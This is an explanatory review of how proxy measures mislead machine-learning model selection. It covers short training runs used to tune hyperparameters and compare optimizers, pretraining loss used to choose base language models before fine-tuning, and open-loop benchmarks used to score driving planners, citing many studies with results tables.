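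*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) tests a method much closer to the one that failed for Wu and colleagues. The method adjusts learning rate, momentum and weight decay every 10 steps, based on the last few steps. Starting from random values, it did far better than keeping those values fixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the average test loss was 0.37, against 0.92 with fixed values. Again the comparison is with random settings, and the starting learning rates ranged from one millionth to 0.1.

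Clarke and colleagues also measured the benefit of a longer horizon, using problems shortened enough to make looking ahead over the whole run practical. On three small numerical datasets, the full horizon lowered the typical error by roughly a quarter to two fifths. On Fashion-MNIST it made no useful difference. This is nearly the reverse of what the noisy quadratic model predicts, because Fashion-MNIST was the task with mini-batches, while the main experiments on the small datasets used all the training data at every step and so had no mini-batch noise. One possible reason is that the full-horizon method restarted training dozens of times with improved settings, while the short-horizon method had a single pass of 200 steps in which to recover from a bad start.

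A one-step horizon may also be much worse than a ten-step one. *Hybrid Quantum Selection of Learning Rates in Language-Model Training* (2026) ranks 16 learning-rate profiles after different numbers of steps, starting from three points in one training run. The one-step ranking was unstable, while the rankings after 10 or more steps agreed far better with the ranking after 200. Some of that agreement comes from the design, because the 10-step and 200-step scores came from the same runs on the same sequence of batches. A horizon of 200 steps is also still short, and the digit-recognition schedules that failed at 20,000 steps came from a horizon of 100.

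### Optimizers that change places

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and developers are also tempted to compare optimizers in short runs. AdamW is the usual choice for language models. As Xu (2026) explains in *Survey of Optimizers*, it keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, which give every weight its own step size, and it also applies weight decay. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat a layer's weights as a matrix, so they can rescale combinations of weights as well as single ones. Their inventors have often reported that they reach the same loss as AdamW with only half, or about 70%, as much training data.

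In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the training data from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They measured each alternative's speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative needed.

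The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once while the learning rate decayed, so a ranking taken partway through a run could differ from the final one. The noisy quadratic model suggests a reason, although Wen and colleagues did not test it: before decay, the loss includes noise that will soon disappear, and some optimizers may carry more of it than others. They recommend comparing only final checkpoints. (Whether decay still looks good after fine-tuning is a separate question.)

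Full runs at a small scale can mislead too. The best speedup that any optimizer gave over AdamW was about 1.4 for the smallest models and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved results on standard tests of language ability. A curve fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation, and developers have used Muon for much larger models, including Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

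The effect of run length is less consistent than the effect of model size. In the runs of Wen and colleagues, the advantage of the matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of data. Muon was the best of them on smaller amounts but fell behind two others, Soap and Kron, at eight times the Chinchilla amount. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that many methods beat AdamW when a 124-million-parameter model was trained on only 1 or 2 billion tokens, but that AdamW narrowed the gap with Soap and a version of Muon as training continued. They warn that the winners of public "speedruns", contests to reach a given loss quickly, may not suit long training. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a third pattern, in which Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times less data than AdamW at most run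 lengths. ADANA, also tested in that study, began behind Muon and caught up in longer runs.

Differences in method probably explain some of this disagreement. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their ranking and that of Semenov and colleagues to batch size, since small batches have noisier gradients and favour optimizers that average out the noise. Semenov and colleagues also tuned most settings on 2.1 billion tokens and kept them for longer runs. When they tuned again at 16.8 billion tokens, AdamW did better when it averaged squared gradients over many more steps. Even a full-length comparison can therefore contain a short-horizon error if the optimizers use settings tuned on shorter runs. Because the three studies give three different answers, nobody can predict which way a short run will err about a new optimizer.

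### Weak baselines

Part of the reported advantage of new optimizers comes from badly tuned baselines, not from limited coverage. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe that many papers had used for AdamW and changed only its learning rate. On a model with 100 million parameters, this made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as many papers had claimed for rival optimizers over AdamW. A comparison against a badly tuned baseline is wrong even at the model size and training length tested, so testing over a wider range would not correct it.

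Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared ordinary Muon with a variant that weakens its weight decay as the learning rate falls. On a model with 1.9 million active parameters (the ones it uses for any given token), the variant led by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, when both methods used the same settings. After Xin tuned both methods, the lead shrank by over 90%, to 0.0026.

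The lead that remained after tuning grew with model size. In a simpler tuning procedure that was practical for Xin to repeat on larger models, it rose from 0.0036 at 1.9 million active parameters to 0.0051 at 15 million. A small-scale test would thus have understated the variant's value, the opposite of the shrinking advantage that Wen and colleagues found. The comparison is between two versions of Muon and does not include AdamW. The evidence is also thin because Xin tested only three model sizes, all tiny, and did a single run per setting at the two larger ones.

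Poor tuning may explain why the advantage of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW shrinks with model size. Tuning large models thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers carry settings over from small ones. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, a response to an earlier version of the results from Wen and colleagues, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as models grow. With their rules, the matrix-based optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speedup soon vanished when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

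Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated computing power needed to reach it. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to predict the best settings for large models, and they checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. They describe no such check for Muon or Soap at that size. If the predicted settings suited AdamW better than the other optimizers, the fall to 1.1 would partly result from tuning error. The results of Qiu and colleagues make this plausible, though their runs also differed in other ways.

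### Measuring the trend

One way to avoid tuning everything at full scale is to measure how the best setting changes with run length or model size and extrapolate that change, instead of reusing the best setting from one short run. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula for the loss, as a function of warmup and run length, to results from the first 32,000 steps, then used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The loss with these warmups averaged 0.0016 above the best they had tried, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed warmup of about 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for the common rule of using about a tenth of the run for warmup.

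Xin's extrapolation was less accurate. A rule fitted to the two smallest models overshot the best combination of learning rate and weight decay for the third by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the variant, which is large compared with the true difference of 0.0051 between the two optimizers. But the two errors had the same sign and nearly cancelled in the comparison, so the variant would still have led by 0.0045 with the extrapolated settings.

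## Base language models chosen by pretraining loss before fine-tuning

Developers build a chat model in stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Users normally use only the finished model.

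Developers still choose most pretraining settings by the base model's *validation loss*. This is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to this average, so it ranks models in the same order. Measuring validation loss takes little computing power. Scoring a candidate on its final behaviour takes more, because the developer has to fine-tune it, usually at several learning rates, and then run a set of tests.

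Validation here covers only the base model's prediction of ordinary text, while the deployment range is the fine-tuned model's work for users. As with short-horizon bias, the developer scores the candidates before training has finished.

Validation loss does not measure *plasticity*, the ability to learn from further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) assesses plasticity by fine-tuning a base model on a task and then testing it on that task. A model can score well because it learned a lot during fine-tuning or because it already knew a lot, so the score does not isolate learning ability. It is still the right measure for choosing a base model.

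### Weight decay before and after fine-tuning

At each step of AdamW, weight decay shrinks each weight by γλ times its previous value, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Many developers set λ to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, this removes 0.004% of each weight per step.

Han and colleagues compared 38 base models in five groups, changing only the weight decay within each group. They fine-tuned 32 of them on six sets of worked reasoning problems in subjects from mathematics to medicine.

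| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay values tried | Best by pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-0.5B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-1B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-4B | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 11 (5 fine-tuned) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B, overtrained | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the value that performed best after fine-tuning was higher than the value with the lowest pretraining loss. Llama-2-4B showed no gap, but the team tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 on it. If its lowest loss was at 0.5, as in the smaller Llama-2 models, the team could not have found it. For OLMo-2-1B at 20 tokens per parameter, 1.0 was the largest value tried, so the best value after fine-tuning may be above 1.0.

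At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was a fairly good guide. The weight decay with the lowest loss was somewhat too low, but it was correctly higher than the default. The ranking by loss was more clearly reversed among the *overtrained* models. Developers overtrain a small model, giving it far more text than the Chinchilla guideline suggests, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Raising the weight decay from the default of 0.1 to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and 2.706, yet both models with higher loss did better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model with a weight decay of 1.0 averaged 56% on five tests of language and common sense, against 61% for the default model.

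The preferred weight decay probably falls so much in the overtrained group because those runs are longer. A trained weight is roughly a running average of updates over the last 1/(γλ) steps, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At OLMo-2-1B's peak learning rate of 0.0004, a weight decay of 0.1 gives an average over about 25,000 steps. The shorter runs lasted about 14,300 steps and the overtrained ones about 100,000. The weight decay with the best pretraining loss averaged over between a quarter and a third of the run in both cases. The one that performed best after fine-tuning averaged over about 17% of the short run and 8% of the long one. These fractions are rough because the team tried few values on the long run and the learning rate did not stay at its peak.

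The finding held across a range of fine-tuning settings. Han and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B models from the shorter runs on two of the datasets, using 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Higher weight decay in pretraining consistently gave better results, and it also helped on five language and common-sense tasks and in a test of safety training.

Han and colleagues propose three explanations. With higher weight decay, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, identified a text's topic or sentiment more accurately, which suggests that information in the network is easier to use. Higher weight decay also simplified the matrices that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. At a weight decay of 1.0, one kind of matrix needed only about half as many independent directions as before. The third explanation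 is less memorisation, suggested by a narrower gap between training and validation loss. These are all correlations, as they acknowledge. Memorisation also can't explain on its own why choosing by validation loss gives the wrong model, because memorising the training text does not improve predictions on held-out text.

### Learning rates that never decay

Developers lower the learning rate at the end of training because, as in the previous section's noisy quadratic model, this quickly removes the noise in steep directions. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the benefit survives fine-tuning. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters under six schedules with decay and one that held the learning rate constant after warmup. In some runs they added *mid-training*, an intermediate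 stage on higher-quality text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection of instructions, trying a range of learning rates for each.

The table compares the model without decay with the best decayed model on each measure.

| Training before fine-tuning | Parameters | Extra validation loss without decay | Lead after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 billion | 0.071 | 0.3 |
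| Pretraining | 8 billion | 0.127 | 1.1 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 1 billion | 0.062 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 8 billion | 0.102 | 1.1 |
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 1 billion | 0.048 | 0.7 |
| The same, plus mid-training on 500 billion | 1 billion | 0.055 | 1.4 |

The lead of 0.3 points means little by itself, because two of the decayed schedules in that comparison ended 1.0 point apart and differed only in whether the rate fell to zero or to a tenth of its peak. It is better evidence that the model without decay scored higher in all six comparisons. Choosing by loss lowered the score most for the 8-billion-parameter model with mid-training. The schedule with the lowest loss there held the rate constant in pretraining and lowered it to zero in mid-training, and it scored 2.5 points lower than the schedule that never lowered the rate.

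The lead in the first two comparisons was in the average score on three tests, which measured instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge. The best decayed models were still ahead on the knowledge test, MMLU, by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion.

Yano and colleagues attribute the lead to curvature. Fine-tuning moves the weights, and if the pretraining loss rises steeply around the base model, even a small move destroys some of what the model had learned. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the approximation

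rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of the move).

A high learning rate keeps a network out of the most sharply curved regions of the loss. In a quadratic bowl, if the learning rate times the curvature is greater than 2, a weight overshoots its best value by more at each step, so training leaves the region. Lowering the rate lets training settle where the curvature is higher. In the 1-billion-parameter models, decaying the learning rate led to curvature two to three times as high, and across the schedules, higher curvature went with worse results after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71, from only seven models). Curvature was a poor guide to the protein networks, which had finished training. It has a more direct role here because fine-tuning will move the weights.

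Another likely reason is that fine-tuning also lowered the learning rate to zero, which could have removed noise that the constant rate had left in the base model. Yano and colleagues did not test this. The base-model comparison would then have scored the undecayed model with its noise still present and the others with theirs removed. This would explain why the undecayed model's deficit in loss disappears, but not why it finishes ahead.

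Watts and colleagues found errors in the same direction in much smaller models, with 20 million to 150 million parameters. In a 60-million-parameter model, pretraining loss was lowest when the decay covered the last 20% of training, but the trade-off between learning computer code and keeping earlier abilities was best when it covered the last 5%, the shortest decay they tried. A higher peak learning rate also improved the trade-off, even when it was high enough to make the base model worse.

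They also tested *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which steers training toward flatter regions by computing the gradient at each step from a nearby point where the loss is higher. It gave a similar or worse pretraining loss than AdamW. But when they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models trained with each method to the same loss on code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 for the sharpness-aware model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. Using sharpness-aware minimisation only in a mid-training stage of OLMo-2-1B reduced the decline in earlier abilities after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

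### Training on ever more text

Validation loss also favours longer pretraining, because the base model nearly always improves with more text. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining on conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. The 3-trillion-token copy did no better than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They call this decline *catastrophic overtraining*.

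The public checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later ones differed in both learning rate and amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Past a certain amount of text, this extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

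Tuning the learning rate for fine-tuning made the harm from longer pretraining less widespread. In the 30-million-parameter models, longer pretraining eventually worsened predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, but it worsened performance on the new task itself in only two.

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But noise in the weights can now disturb that feature, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the layers and γ is now the size of the noise. The loss after the disturbance therefore changes by

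(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Suppose d is 100 and γ is 0.05, so that 2dγ² is 0.5. With noise, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, learning the weaker feature would have lowered the loss by 0.04, so a developer who measured the loss only without noise would keep training.

The evidence is less clear for larger models. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in the 1-billion-parameter model began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. *EvoLM* (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion to 320 billion tokens and found that the benefit of more pretraining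 shrank, and might have reversed, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The effect may also be specific to language models. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small image models but could make it less stable in OLMo.

Part of the apparent effect of extra text may come from the falling learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped when the rate began to fall, as did a measure of the model's curvature. Curvature also rose at that point in Apertus 8B. The timing suggests that the falling rate was the cause but doesn't prove it, because developers often change the training data in the same phase.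 The falling rate also can't be the only factor in the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, because all of them finished at a rate of zero.

### Learning less or forgetting more

In these results, the setting with the lower pretraining loss tends to produce a model that performs worse after later changes. The model can either learn too little of the new task or lose too much of what it had learned before. Han and colleagues mainly measured the first problem, while Watts and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues concentrated on the second.

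Doing well on new tasks can conflict with retaining earlier abilities. In the experiments on weight decay, the models that did best on new tasks sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities. Rofin and colleagues describe the more sharply curved, overtrained models as more plastic, because each fine-tuning step changes them more. To predict the direction of the error from selecting by pretraining loss, a developer therefore first has to decide whether new skills or old ones matter more in the final product.

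Pretraining loss can mislead in ways other than close fit. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives and data. They then fine-tuned the variants and compared them in pairs. The variant with the lower perplexity performed better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

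The likely cause is that some variants had trained wholly or partly on filling in missing stretches of text, which seems to prepare a model well for fine-tuning but is poor practice for predicting the next token. A perplexity score based on filling gaps picked the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. The best single indicator was a test in which the base model answered questions from supplied documents after seeing five examples. It picked the better model 70% to 77% of the time, and a developer could use it to discard weak candidates before fine-tuning.

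It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. Three separate groups reported in 2026 that learning-rate decay makes a base model more sharply curved or more prone to forgetting, which is good support for that part of the argument. The weight-decay experiment used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and none of these groups repeated it at a larger scale. The largest models fine-tuned in these 2026 studies have 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of MAI-Base-2. Nearly all the fine-tuning was supervised, with the model learning to imitate example answers, whereas developers of leading models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues suggest that in very large or heavily overtrained models, a markedly lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

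### Where pretraining loss remains a good guide

Pretraining loss works best for choosing a base model when the candidates differ greatly in size or computing power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's base models on one held-out dataset. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.80 for the newest models. Each large drop came with new abilities, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics, and all of these models were trained further before release.

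GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in loss by about 0.08, less than the 0.127 that skipping learning-rate decay added to the loss of Yano and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. The two figures come from different texts and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the source of a difference in loss matters as much as its size. A larger model trained on more text has a lower loss mainly because it has learned more, whereas some of the loss that decay removes is only noise, which later training can also remove.

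Even across model generations, pretraining loss doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, though they came almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step.

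## Driving models scored on situations a human driver reached

A modern driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, the car's motion and a route instruction into a planned path for the next few seconds. Most learn by imitation. Developers record people driving and train the network to predict what the driver did next.

In *open-loop* scoring, the model plans a path from each recorded frame, and a program compares the plan with the human's path or checks it for collisions. The car never follows the plan, and the next frame comes from the human's drive. In *closed-loop* scoring, the model drives, usually in a simulator, so each plan affects the next frame. Open-loop scoring takes fewer resources and is easier to repeat, so it is attractive for choosing between models.

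Validation on recorded human driving covers only situations that a human driver reached. Deployment also includes situations that the model's own driving produces, such as pointing a few degrees the wrong way in the middle of a junction. In the earlier cases, every candidate faced the same deployment range, but a driving model's actions partly determine its range. A model that drifts more spends less of its driving in situations that resemble the recordings.

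More recordings don't help, because each one follows the human's path regardless of what the model planned. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as supporting evidence because they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery from them. Replaying recorded conversations with a new chat model has the same limitation.

### How small errors compound

The standard result on accumulating errors appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Suppose a learned policy π differs from the expert's policy π* with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Its total cost J over T steps then satisfies

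J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square comes from the worst case, in which one mistake takes the policy somewhere the expert never went and the policy gets every later step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and on average about T/2 steps remain after it, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly εT²/2 when ε is small.

If a model that makes ten decisions a second errs on 0.1% of the human's frames and never recovers from a mistake, it gets about 19 of its 200 steps wrong on average over 20 seconds. Over 40 seconds it gets about 71 of 400 wrong, nearly four times as many. A model with the same error rate that recovers immediately averages 0.2 wrong steps over 20 seconds and 0.4 over 40. Open-loop scoring rates these two models equally. It would also rank the model that never recovers above one that recovers immediately but errs on 0.2% of the human's frames, although the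 second would average only 0.4 wrong steps in 20 seconds.

Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which errors grow only in proportion to T. If ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On an open road u is usually small, because a good driver can correct a slight drift within a few steps. Developers using this bound have to measure ε while the model drives.

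### Good scores without cameras

For several years, many researchers compared driving models on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. The main score was the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. An early warning came from AD-MLP, a small network that scored near the top without camera input, using the car's motion and its past path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path because a human driver had produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only the car's speed, acceleration and heading angle, and a command such as "turn left".

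They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based models that also took the car's motion as input. They also measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
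| VAD with blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

The car was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so continuing its present motion was usually right. In the rest, the car's motion still hints at what the human has already decided, since a driver brakes before turning. Relying on this motion works much less well in deployment, where it results from the model's own earlier plans. VAD relied on it heavily. Blanking every camera image raised VAD's distance error by only 0.09 metres, while halving the speed value it was given raised the error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres.

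The score could also get worse when a model got better at staying on the road. When Li and colleagues also trained a simple camera-based model to recognise map features, its average distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60% and its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Its overall collision rate still rose, because it did worse on straight roads and turns made up only 13% of the evaluation data. Reweighting could reduce this part of the problem, because the recordings did include turns.

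In *Driving on Memory* (2026), two models without cameras fell substantially further behind a camera-based model, DrivoR, in a closed-loop test, where all three had to drive. The test covered the same short period as the open-loop one, but after the first step the models could no longer build on the human driver's speed and acceleration. The gap was modest in another simulator, where one of the camera-free models scored 32.2% and DrivoR scored 36.4%. *Driving on Memory* attributes the smaller gap to limited interaction with other traffic.

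Researchers still use the older measures. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) compared UniAD and VAD in motorway roadworks, using each model's distance from the recorded path and its collision rate over at most two seconds.

### Predicting the driver and driving the car

nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, scores planners both ways. Its open-loop score compares an eight-second forecast with the human's path. Its closed-loop score covers 15 seconds of simulated driving and penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. Planners receive the true positions of everything around them, so the test is of planning alone. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, report these scores out of 100:

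| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

Rank transfer across the six models is −0.77. PDM-Open, the open-loop winner, is a small network that sees only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route. IDM is a formula from 2000 that follows the centre of a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. If IDM takes a different lane from the human, its open-loop score drops sharply even though it drives safely. In one of the paper's examples, PDM-Open picks the human's lane, makes small errors, extends them in its next plans and eventually leaves the road.

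Individual design choices also moved open-loop and closed-loop scores in opposite directions. When a version of PDM-Open without the centre line was given two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, which receives no information about the car's own motion, drove best of the learned planners.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic follows rules similar to its own. This advantage can't explain much of IDM's lead, since IDM scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

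A planner can do well on both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The nuPlan controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues kept that part of PDM-Closed's plan and used a network to adjust the rest. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the car made the same manoeuvres. When the network adjusted the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. A developer choosing between these two versions by open-loop score would pick the one that drives much worse.

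### Models that could not make a turn

The paper *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that keeps the recorded frames but drops the comparison with the human's path. A model plans four seconds ahead from one frame, and a program simulates the car following that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the model avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A serious failure on either brings the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the model keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. This score correlated with closed-loop driving better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The correlation was stronger when the closed-loop runs lasted four seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors compound.

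A second version, from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds plans made from images rendered near the human's later position. A model still never sees a view that its own plan produced, as Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, point out. They tested whether models with high NAVSIM scores could make an ordinary turn at a junction. (The title is Chinese slang for "utterly awful".)

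The evaluation used 269 turns of about a right angle from three photorealistic simulators built from real recordings: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. On HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starting points. A model failed if it left the road, caused a collision, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. Running a red light did not count as a failure.

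| Model | NAVSIM score, version 2 | AlpaSim turns passed (%) | Odyssey turns passed (%) | HUGSIM turns passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

On 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human was turning, the first four models produced a successful plan 86% to 95% of the time. In closed loop, the same four passed only 9% to 68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. About a tenth of the failures in the simulators were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

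The error in the models' absolute scores is very large, but the evidence that the models are ranked wrongly is weaker. Of the four models, garage has the lowest NAVSIM score and the highest average pass rate. However, it receives more detailed route information than the others, and without that extra detail it would fall to third place by pass rate.

The NAVSIM turns were easy for reasons that don't apply when a model drives. In about half the samples the car was already turning, and every model continued the turn at least 99% of the time. A model that planned to go straight at the start of a turn seldom left the road within four seconds, so it scored almost as well as one that turned. Removing garage's route information lowered its NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but its pass rate in the simulators by 7 to 29 percentage points.

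The unmeasured skill was therefore partly the ability to follow an instruction. DrivoR responds reliably to a turn command only at low speed. The human drivers in NAVSIM's turning samples had already slowed down, but DrivoR was typically travelling at 8.6 metres per second at the HUGSIM junctions where it failed to turn. When Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed reading of 2 metres per second in 110 of these cases, it turned in 63 and passed 33. The command has little effect on WA-JEPA. Given a command to go straight on, it still followed the human's turn in 279 of 300 NAVSIM test turns, because the images showed where the road went.

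### A few degrees at the junction

Compounding error also appears in LaWanle. At the human's recorded positions inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plans, measured two seconds ahead, strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. When garage was driving, they did so in 12% of frames.

Gao and colleagues then looked at turns that a model passed from some starting points and failed from others. The car's approach to the junction did not explain the difference. Ten metres before the junction, the car's heading in four out of five starts was within 2° of its heading in the successful ones, and two in five of these starts still failed. The paths separated inside the junction. Five metres past the entry, the failing car was further from the human driver's heading than the passing car in 82% of pairs of failed and successful runs.

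To test whether heading was the cause, they rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction on turns that a model normally passed. This made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, their own trained model 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. WA-JEPA failed when the car pointed towards the outside of the turn, and the other two failed when it pointed towards the inside. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

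They also ran the experiment in reverse. On turns that normally failed, they rotated each plan by the car's heading error before passing it to the controller, typically by 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. With this correction, 36 of 71 turns succeeded, compared with three when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction. No model could use the correction in practice, because it requires knowing the human's path, but the result is strong evidence that many of these failures came from steering back too little.

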